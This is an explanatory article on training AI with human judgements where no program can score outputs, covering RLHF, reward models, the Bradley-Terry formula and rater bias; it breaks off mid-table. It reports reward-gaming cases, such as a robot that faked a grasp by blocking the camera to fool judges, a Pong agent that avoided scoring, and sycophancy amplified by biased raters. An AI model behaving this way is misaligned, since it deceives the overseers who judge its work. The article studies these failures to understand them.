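# Human judgement as the training signal for AI tasks that no program can score

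## What it means for a task to have no programmatic reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, or model, by trial and error. The model produces an output, the output receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward outputs become more likely. For some tasks, a short program can supply the reward. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, the program runs the function on a few hundred lists and compares the results with the right answers (programmers call this a unit test). If the task is to prove a theorem in a formal language, a proof checker goes through the proof line by line and accepts or rejects it. A program that scores outputs is called a programmatic reward function. It gives the same output the same score every time, uses very little computing power, and can score millions of outputs.

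No program can score a model's advice to a patient about whether to stop a blood-pressure drug, or its plan for a year of research. Two doctors may disagree about the advice, and the patient's health six months later will depend on much besides it. Developers who want to train a model on such tasks need people to evaluate its outputs. Researchers call these people raters, annotators, labellers or evaluators; "judge" is the plainest word for all of them.

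Verifier's law, which Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree rather than just passed or failed. The law is a rule of thumb, not a measured relationship, but it explains why medical advice is awkward to train on. Doctors only partly agree on what good advice is, they need minutes to check an answer, and their verdicts track quality loosely.

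### Crisp and fuzzy, easy and hard to supervise

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, wrote about "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks in November 2024 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) adopts the two words as the ends of a spectrum. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. The paper's examples are proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. It is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

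In a conference talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) gave examples from the fuzzy end: which of two replies from an AI assistant is less offensive, whether a statement is true, and whether a human was harmed at some point in a long series of actions by an AI agent. Leike assumes that these questions have a ground truth, meaning the actual quality or correctness of the output, whether or not a judge can see it. Developers usually cannot observe this ground truth directly, so they have to build proxies for it.

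People judge some fuzzy tasks well and others badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of recognising a bus in an image, which almost anyone can do even though hardly anyone could write down rules for it. They call this kind of fuzzy task easy to supervise. (The example also meets only one half of the definition, since people rarely disagree about buses.) On other fuzzy tasks, which they call hard to supervise, human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in, without supporting evidence, because they thought light needed something to travel through. These physicists were wrong even though they were experts and largely agreed with one another. Much of research is hard to supervise in this sense.

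For a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise, a developer can pay people to judge outputs and trust most of what they report, but on a hard-to-supervise task their judgements will be somewhat biased. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects AI to automate tasks much sooner if they are merely expensive to check than if they are hard to verify for other reasons. That seems right, since a larger budget can pay for more checking but doesn't correct the judges' mistakes.

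### What tests leave out of code

Code is supposed to be clearly right or wrong. Open-source software projects are a good place to test how much a programmatic reward can measure, because they have both tests and maintainers who judge the code. The maintainers read each proposed change (a patch, or pull request) and decide whether to merge it. Most coding benchmarks use only tests and count a patch as correct if it passes them.

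METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, first compared the two standards on a small scale. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), its staff gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's patches passed the tests 38% of the time. The staff then read 15 patches closely, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood, although four of the 15 had passed every test. They recorded what was wrong:

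| Problem | Share of the 11 patches that failed the tests | Share of the 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed were much more likely to do their main job. On everything else they seem about as bad as the patches that failed, though percentages based on four patches are unreliable. METR's staff roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours. The staff who made these estimates did not maintain the projects, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

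METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger comparison, based on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that uses tests to grade patches for 500 real issues. METR hired four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of those issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had merged years before. Nobody told the maintainers which patches were written by humans.

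The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore scales the scores so that 68% counts as 100%, and a model scores 50% if the maintainers accept 34% of its patches. On that scale, the models' scores from the tests were about 24 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half the patches that passed the tests. Some of their objections concerned style and project conventions, but other patches broke code elsewhere or did not fix the issue, and the tests had missed this.

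METR does not read the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which human developers normally get, and the newest of the five dates from 2025. Tests can also be too strict. When the maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, they found a valid one for only one issue, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from pull requests can reject acceptable solutions because their writers meant them to check one specific change. Reviewers also accepted only 68% of the patches that a maintainer had once approved. Some of these rejections may come from the unusual conditions (old issues, no automatic checks to rely on), but some presumably come from how people judge code.

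Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has tried to write down the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, turning their sense of what they would merge into explicit criteria. Tests check some of these criteria. An AI grader (a model that evaluates outputs in place of a human judge) checks others, such as readability, using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers a hard stop.

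One example shows a flaw that a test cannot detect. The task was to route every warning message in a program through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. For now, the user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes where the function sends its output, only the first line will go to the new destination, so the patch fails the maintainer's criteria.

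In October 2026 Cognition released a harder version, described in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), with more hard stops and more weight on requirements the instructions leave unstated. For instance, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug appears in neighbouring code, the model should fix both. The best model at release, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, against 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Stricter criteria explain only part of the drop, because the tasks also became larger, and the score is a weighted total of criteria met, not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. Still, models that scored close together on the older version are now far apart. Tests can check much of the work in coding, but they could check far less for a developer who wanted to score medical advice in the same way.

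### Training on people's choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the judges' standard by having them apply it, so they don't need to write it down. The method has four steps.

1. The model produces outputs, for example two answers to the same question.
2. A judge compares the two and picks the better one.
3. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each output a score, higher for outputs that judges tend to prefer.
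4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The cycle then repeats with the improved model. It uses a reward model because people are slow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would be too expensive for a person to score in full. A reward model can learn from a small sample and score the rest.

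Their best-known demonstration taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. The person spent less than four seconds on each comparison on average, which is consistent with the three to five seconds taken by the contractors who judged the paper's other tasks. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot had meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice, so the person can have watched only around one per cent of it.

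The researchers were able to write a programmatic reward for the backflip. Their formula multiplied a measure of backward roll by a sum with small terms for height, joint motion and backward sliding. It took two hours to write, and the resulting flip worked but looked less elegant than the one trained on a person's choices. A backflip is therefore only mildly fuzzy, and it is easy to supervise. The judges were the researchers themselves, who knew exactly what they wanted, so the result shows only that the four steps can work when the judge is right.

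The cycle has to repeat because a reward model can capture only part of the goal if all the comparisons are gathered at the start of training. Christiano and colleagues also found this in 2017. In the video game Pong, gathering the comparisons this way sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on forever.

### Truth, judgement and prediction

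RLHF involves three quantities that are easily confused: the output's actual quality (the ground truth), a human's judgement of that quality, and the reward model's prediction of that judgement. The model in training receives only the prediction as a reward.

Video games let researchers see all three, because the game's own score can stand in for the ground truth. Christiano and colleagues hid the score from the training process and had contractors compare clips. They then repeated the training with a program that always preferred the higher-scoring clip instead of the contractors. On most of the games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of program answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program answers. The researchers suspected that the shortfall came from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of their work.

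In the Pong case, the reward model learned the goal incompletely from correct answers. With a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, the error came from the judges instead. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that on video it only appeared to be holding it. The judges mistook this for a grasp and approved it, so training reinforced the behavior. The reward model may well have predicted their judgements perfectly.

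Errors in the judgement itself come in two sorts, and measurement theory separates them with a simple equation. Write *q* for the true quality of an output and *j* for one judge's score. Then

*j* = *q* + *b* + *e*

where *e* is random error, which differs from one judgement to the next and averages out to zero, and *b* is systematic error, or bias, which leans the same way each time. Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, judges typically miss by 2 points in either direction for no particular reason, and they all add 1 point because the answer is long. A single score might be anything from 4 to 10. The average of 100 independent scores will be close to 7, since the typical random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, here from 2 points to 0.2. It will not get closer to 6 however many judges the developer hires.

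When Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model, they allowed for random error by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. The error with the gripper was systematic. Every judge who watched through that camera would have been inclined to make the same mistake, so a thousand more comparisons would have reinforced it. The researchers instead helped judges gauge depth by adding thick white lines to the picture.

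The equation assumes that *q* exists, which may not hold for a fuzzy task. If two good doctors still disagree after a long discussion, perhaps neither is wrong. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggest that the right answer could be defined as the one a person would give after others had pointed out their biases, with all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to remain even then, and they would have an AI system recognise these and act cautiously. They also doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mixture of processes rather than a rational core with errors added.

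### How people answer is an empirical question

Irving and Askell base their main argument on a training scheme in which developers ask people many questions about what is better or worse, train a model on the answers, and then train an AI system to do well according to that model. If people answered every question reliably and accurately, the only remaining uncertainties would concern machine learning. Irving and Askell give several reasons why people don't. Quick answers mostly reflect fast, intuitive thinking, which has known biases, but developers also want slow deliberation. Judges also lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, for example, may require knowing both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, are too large for anyone to work through in the time available. And sometimes the right answer depends on a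 community's customs, so a judge from elsewhere will get it wrong.

The wording of a question can also affect how accurately people answer it. "Do you prefer A or B?" may draw a less accurate answer than the same question with an argument attached. Researchers have to test on people which wording works better, for whom and on which subjects, because no theorem about learning algorithms can settle it. A better algorithm does not remove the need for these tests, because an algorithm that fits the judges' answers more closely also fits their mistakes more closely. Irving and Askell add that most AI safety researchers are trained in machine learning, which does not teach them to design careful experiments on human subjects. They call for social scientists to run such experiments, at first with people in the roles that AI would later play.

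Part of their case is out of date. In 2019 AI systems could not hold a serious discussion in ordinary language, so researchers could study realistic questions only through experiments with people alone. Today's models can, so researchers can have people judge them directly. The central claim does not depend on that, and Irving, at least, still holds it. He is a co-author of *AI alignment is a human problem*, a later paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that human judgements enter at every stage of training, from the choice of data to the oversight of finished systems, and that researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social properties of those judgements. The paper names five bottlenecks: judgement that is biased and shifts with context, values that differ and conflict, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what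 would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise.

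## How human comparisons become a reward

Whatever form the judgements take, they must be converted into one number per output. The usual method is a formula that predicts which of two outputs a judge will choose, and it works only as well as its assumptions about how judges make mistakes.

### Rating, choosing and ranking

A judge giving numerical ratings scores one answer at a time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a typical scale on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. To use such a scale consistently, a judge must apply the same standard for a 4 all day. Two judges who agree about which answers are better can still give different numbers if one is stricter.

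Strict and lenient judges may score the same answer differently, but they can still agree on which of two answers is better. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that such pairwise choices are often easier to collect and more reliable than numerical scores. However, a choice doesn't show how good either answer is, because the judge's response is recorded the same way whether both are excellent or both are wrong.

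Some developers also ask how strongly the judge prefers the better answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie option. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer the judge preferred. Meta used the strength for Llama 2, adding a term that required a strongly preferred answer to outscore the other answer by a wider margin. The team dropped the term for Llama 3 because it helped less as training scaled up.

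For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had judges rank between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, so each pair takes little effort, but the judge has to keep all nine answers in mind, and the ranking provides less information than 36 separate judgements. If developers shuffle these pairs into the data as though they were unrelated, the reward model overfits, learning the peculiarities of those prompts instead of what makes answers good. OpenAI therefore averaged over the pairs from each prompt so that together they counted as one training example.

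A developer can also ask for ratings on several criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and combine them afterwards. The obvious method is a weighted sum, but it can fail badly because some judges don't combine criteria that way. A doctor, for example, may judge advice by its weakest point. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume only that a better score on one criterion never lowers a judge's overall score. They prove that for some judges who fit this description, a weighted sum predicts the overall score about as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor. When a judge instead chooses between two responses, the judge combines the criteria, and the developer doesn't need to know how.

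### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose 100 judges compare answers A and B, and 73 choose A. The standard model assumes that each answer has a hidden reward, *r*, and that judges usually but not always choose the answer with the higher one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. In their version, each item has a positive strength, and the probability that A wins is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Setting the strength of an answer with reward *r* to exp(βr) gives the formula above. AI researchers often call the version with β the Boltzmann model, or Boltzmann rationality.

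The parameter β describes how consistently judges follow the reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come ever closer to always choosing the better answer. The formula gives these shares of judges who choose the better answer:

| Reward gap | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

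With β = 1, then, 73 choices out of 100 correspond to a reward gap of 1.

The Bradley-Terry formula can also be derived from random error, by assuming that a judge perceives each answer's reward plus an error and picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. If they follow a normal distribution instead, the result is the Thurstone model, which usually leads to very similar rewards. In both models the errors favour neither answer, so neither model includes the systematic error *b* from the equation *j* = *q* + *b* + *e*.

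### The training loss

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. Training it requires a loss, which measures how badly its current scores fit the judges' choices.

For any comparison, the scores imply a probability that the judge would choose as the judge in fact did. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities, and the best scores are those that make the product as large as possible. Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute, so developers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign, so that better scores mean a lower loss. The loss for one comparison is then

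loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(−β(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

With β = 1, the loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Training then raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. That probability is 27% in the first case and 73% in the second, so the scores change more when the model had given the actual choice a low probability.

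When judges disagree about a pair, their choices pull the scores in opposite directions. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of judges who chose A, which happens when

β(r_A − r_B) = log(share for A / share for B)

Again with β = 1, a share of 73% gives a gap of 1, and 90% gives 2.2. In practice few pairs receive more than a handful of judgements, so the reward model, which learns only from those judgements, has to estimate the shares by generalising from similar pairs. But with plenty of data and a flexible enough model, its gaps approach those that this equation gives.

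### What comparisons leave undetermined

Only differences between rewards appear in the formula. If a developer adds 10 to every score, the predictions stay the same, so no amount of data can determine the zero point. Judges also compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own zero point. If medical advice scores 3 and a poem scores 2, the advice is not necessarily better, or even acceptable.

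The scale is undetermined too, because doubling all rewards and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. In the table above, 73% appears for a gap of 0.5 with β = 2, a gap of 1 with β = 1, and a gap of 2 with β = 0.5. Developers usually fix the scale by convention, setting β to 1.

A developer may give each judge a separate β and allow negative values, to catch people who consistently pick the worse answer. Even the sign of the rewards can then become uncertain, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β again leaves the predictions unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind for robot control and shows that the data alone cannot determine which version is right. To pick the right sign, its method has to assume that reliable judges outnumber those who are systematically wrong. In simulations where that was true,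 it succeeded about 99% of the time.

### Four assumptions about judges

The standard model assumes that one underlying reward explains everybody's choices. When judges have different values, this assumption fails, and the reward model learns a compromise that depends on who did the judging and how often. Pairwise choices are not enough to identify the mixture of judges who made them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers.

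The model also rules out cycles. If 73% of judges prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the score gaps add up, and the model predicts that 88% will prefer A to C. Real preferences can form a cycle because different qualities stand out in different comparisons. A may beat B on accuracy, B may beat C on tone, and C may beat A because it is shorter. If all three majorities are equally large, the reward model fits them best by giving the three answers the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair.

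*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that standard practice treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference, which averages out with enough labels. For this to work, the errors have to be independent, but a judge's standard may drift over hundreds of comparisons in a row, and many judges may share a misconception.

Finally, the standard model assumes that all judges and all comparisons are equally reliable, which is the easiest assumption to relax. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate the rewards and a separate β for each judge from the same comparisons. They tested this on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 online workers had said which of two photographed faces was older. Checked against the recorded ages, the plain Bradley-Terry model put 79.01% of pairs in the right order, and their method 79.21%.

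That is hardly any gain, probably because the dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who made up as much as 44% of the workforce, the plain model became much worse, while methods that estimate each judge's reliability held up best. The assumption therefore matters much more when the judges haven't been screened.

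*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further and estimates the reliability of each comparison. Its method can recover the right preferences only if most comparisons are reliable, much as the method of Hosseini and colleagues requires most judges to be reliable. Both methods identify a minority that is inconsistent with the rest, so neither helps against an error that nearly everyone makes.

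### Why more data does not remove a shared bias

In an invented example, answer A is better than answer B by 0.5, but B is longer, and judges give it an undeserved bonus of 0.8 for length. They therefore behave as though B were better by 0.3, and with β = 1 they choose A only 43% of the time, compared with 62% without the bonus. There is evidence that real judges also give length undeserved credit.

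If the developer collects 25 comparisons of this pair, A has about a 23% chance of winning the majority. With 101 comparisons the chance falls below 7%, and with 1,001 it is about one in a million. More data therefore makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer. With unlimited data, the reward model scores B exactly 0.3 higher than A.

Random error differs from bias because a lower β moves every share towards 50% but never past it. Suppose the judges have no bias but are very careless, with a β of 0.25. They choose A 53% of the time. The majority is still right, and more data makes that clearer, although the developer may need a thousand comparisons to see a definite difference.

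*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contains the same argument in general form, for judges who favour answers that agree with the user. In its analysis, the learned reward favours agreement if the judges do, even with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them perfectly.

A developer who knows which feature misleads the judges can include it in the formula. Shejole and colleagues describe two earlier models that do this. FactorBT has terms for irrelevant features such as an item's position on the screen, and BARP gives each judge a bias for or against a group of items. In the invented case, the developer would add a term for the difference in length, estimate it from all the data, and leave it out when calculating the reward. This requires pairs in which the longer answer is not the better one, and the developer must be right that length itself deserves no reward. Longer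 answers are sometimes better because they are more complete, and subtracting everything associated with length would then also subtract some of the quality.

### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to deal with many biases at once, without a separate term for each. They use an AI model to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lower β for the suspect choices.

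The best-known example is the Linda problem, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is 31, outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people pick the second, but it can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A judge's β would be low for picking the second answer and high for picking the first.

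For each comparison the formula is

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. D is the detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the chosen answer reflects a bias, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. The resulting β then goes into the usual loss. When it is close to 0, the loss is nearly the same whatever the scores are, so the comparison teaches the reward model almost nothing. For their larger dataset the researchers used k = 30 and θ = 0.40. A detector score of 0.2 then gives a β of almost 1, and a score of 0.6 gives 0.002. In effect the formula is a filter that keeps some comparisons and discards the others.

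The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions that test for biases. BRU has 205 questions about eight biases. CogBias has about 30,000 test cases, and they used 29 of its bias types. They turned each question into a pair, one answer correct and one typical of the bias, and generated the preference labels themselves. In the main experiment, three labels favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. On CogBias, the trained models gave the correct answer this often:

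| Biased labels for each correct label | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, Mistral-7B was right 42.4% of the time. The column for fixed β agrees with the theory. When the labels are evenly split, the model hardly changes. When three in four labels favour the biased answer, that answer gets the higher reward, and the trained model gives that answer almost every time. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, as expected, because lowering β for every comparison only changes the scale.

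On BRU, the adjusted model was right 49.2% of the time, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed versions. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions that difference was not statistically significant.

These experiments used no human judgements. The researchers designed the errors in the labels, every question had a known answer, and a single bias explained each wrong choice. People who judge medical advice or research plans make mistakes that follow less simple patterns. Detecting the more biased of two answers in the experiments was also nearly the same as detecting the wrong one, so a developer with a detector this good could arguably use it to choose the answers without any labels.

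The detector also makes mistakes. On CogBias it identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs, even after the researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types where it tended to pick the less biased answer and reversed its scores for those types. For the 21 types where it was more than 85% accurate, the trained model improved by over 80 points compared with fixed β. For the four types where it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. The method can remove a bias only if the detector can identify it. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since an AI model determines which of people's stated preferences to disregard. That risk is greater on fuzzy tasks, where an unusual choice may reflect expertise or different values.

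### Values and biases in the same choices

Researchers had tried to model irrational people before, mostly to infer their goals from their actions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. With a model that allows only for random error, researchers cannot infer that the student underestimated the work. If they assume the wrong bias, such as a strong preference for immediate rewards, they may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

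Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how much damage a wrong model of a person does by simulating people whose true goals they knew. When they treated a systematically biased person as only noisy, the inferred goals were sometimes worse than their initial guess. But they could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one if they modelled the bias correctly. A rational driver, for instance, might merge into the same lane whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake and so reveals the preference. Modelling the right type of bias improved the inference even when its assumed strength was slightly off.

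Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn a person's bias from their behaviour. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network modelled planning so imprecisely that the loss in accuracy outweighed the benefit.

Behaviour alone also cannot reveal a person's goals, even in principle. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a combination of goals and a planner, the process that turns goals into actions. It proves that any goals fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who pursues a goal competently acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always does the worst possible thing for it. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one and some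 other absurd explanations are simpler. Excluding them requires an assumption about people that does not come from their behaviour, such as that they usually act roughly in line with their goals.

For the two answers, a 43% share for A fits two accounts equally well. Either A is better by 0.5 and judges give length an undeserved 0.8, or B is better by 0.3 and the judges have no bias. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *From Observation to Intervention* for a person who chooses repeatedly between slot machines. If a machine pays out half the time and the person mistakes one loss in five for a win, they will behave exactly like an unbiased person at a machine that pays out 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot do better than guess which case is true, however long the person plays.

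The observer can sometimes learn more by interfering. If the observer makes the machine stop paying for a while, an unbiased player gives up on it, but a player with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, keeps playing. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can identify confirmation bias if the player is already confident enough in the machine. It can fail to identify a fixed bias that does not depend on the player's beliefs. A developer could similarly cut the padding from answer B and ask the judges again. If A's share rises from 43% to 62%, length accounts for the difference, though someone still has to decide that the padding had no value.

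## Instability and bias in a single judge's answers

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a judge who picks answer A over answer B prefers A, apart from some random error. But when the screen offers two buttons, people with no preference still click one, and the dataset records that click like any other.

### Answers without an opinion

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that developers should find out whether judges' answers express preferences before debating how to combine them. It draws on sixty years of research outside machine learning. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same survey questions at different times, their earlier and later answers on several political issues were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, to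 be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder form of the problem in 1995. He argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind, so the preference can change the next time they are asked. People may choose A over B yet rate B higher. They also respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing. If judges of AI outputs behave this way, switching from ratings to pairwise choices may change which answer wins.

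Judges with firm opinions can disagree because the wording of the task lets them interpret it differently. When asked which reply is more helpful, one judge may look for information, another for emotional support, and another for something they can act on. A developer could mistake this for a difference in values and train a personalised model for each judge, when a clearer question would have removed much of the disagreement.

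Ghafouri and colleagues sort judges' answers into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Signal | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the judge answers because the task requires it | None | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | Weak | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
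| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a badly designed task | None | Repair the task or screen the judges |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may still be vague | Strongest | Train on it, and represent differences between people |

They regard these types as regions of a spectrum, and one answer can have features of several. They also expect many ordinary comparisons, especially between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one, to express genuine preferences. They are mainly concerned with questions about values, such as whether a reply is harmful, politically neutral or appropriate.

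### Asking the judge again

A single answer isn't enough to tell which type it is, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking again under slightly different conditions and checking whether the answer stays the same. If a judge rates the same item differently a week later, the first answer may have been a non-attitude. If the rating changes when the same content is worded differently, the judge probably constructed the preference from the wording. A choice that changes when two answers swap places suggests that the judge took the first acceptable option, which psychologists call satisficing. Researchers can also compare a judge's ratings of several items that involve the same value to see whether they form a coherent position.

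For the first check, the score for judge *a* is simply the share of repeated items that received the same answer:

consistency(*a*) = (number of repeated items answered the same way) / (number of repeated items)

With two options, coin-flipping would produce a score near 0.5. On a 100-point scale, where exact matches are rare, the researchers count two ratings as the same if they are within 15 points of each other.

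In the cheapest consistency check, a developer repeats 5% to 8% of each judge's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. A thorough check, with a second round of judging after a week or two and interviews with some of the judges, adds at least half to the cost. A judge who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check, which is why the interviews matter. To detect such a misreading, researchers have to ask judges how they understood the question, or test statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same items.

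### Evidence from two datasets

Preference datasets rarely contain repeated items, but Ghafouri and colleagues used two that at least allow a comparison. In one of them, PRISM, people score AI models' replies in conversation. The researchers looked for pairs of nearly identical prompts where the same judge's scores differed by 15 points or more, and found 136 among 683 candidates.

This count overstates the inconsistency, because more than half of the 136 pairs contained different replies, and a judge may reasonably score two replies to the same prompt differently. When the researchers required the same prompt, reply and model, 44 cases remained, and the judge's scores in these differed by 35 points on average. Their other headline figure for PRISM, that the typical judge gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs, is probably overstated for the same reason.

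They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. In one, a judge had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which is hard to explain by any preference. Another 14 cases were constructed preferences. For example, one judge gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases were artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's message, which the same judge had also scored at 1. The last case was a political question on which the judge seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

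The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. This follows almost directly from their definition, because they used the label where they could think of no plausible preference about the content. They acknowledge that the classification is interpretive and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently. The 44 cases also cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only pairs with large differences. A judge might also score a greeting differently because of the other replies they had just seen.

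The second dataset consists of requests that people might make to an AI model, not of AI outputs. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests with similar content. They found seven such pairs and considered three of them equivalent in everything but wording:

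| Subject of the two requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Judges whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
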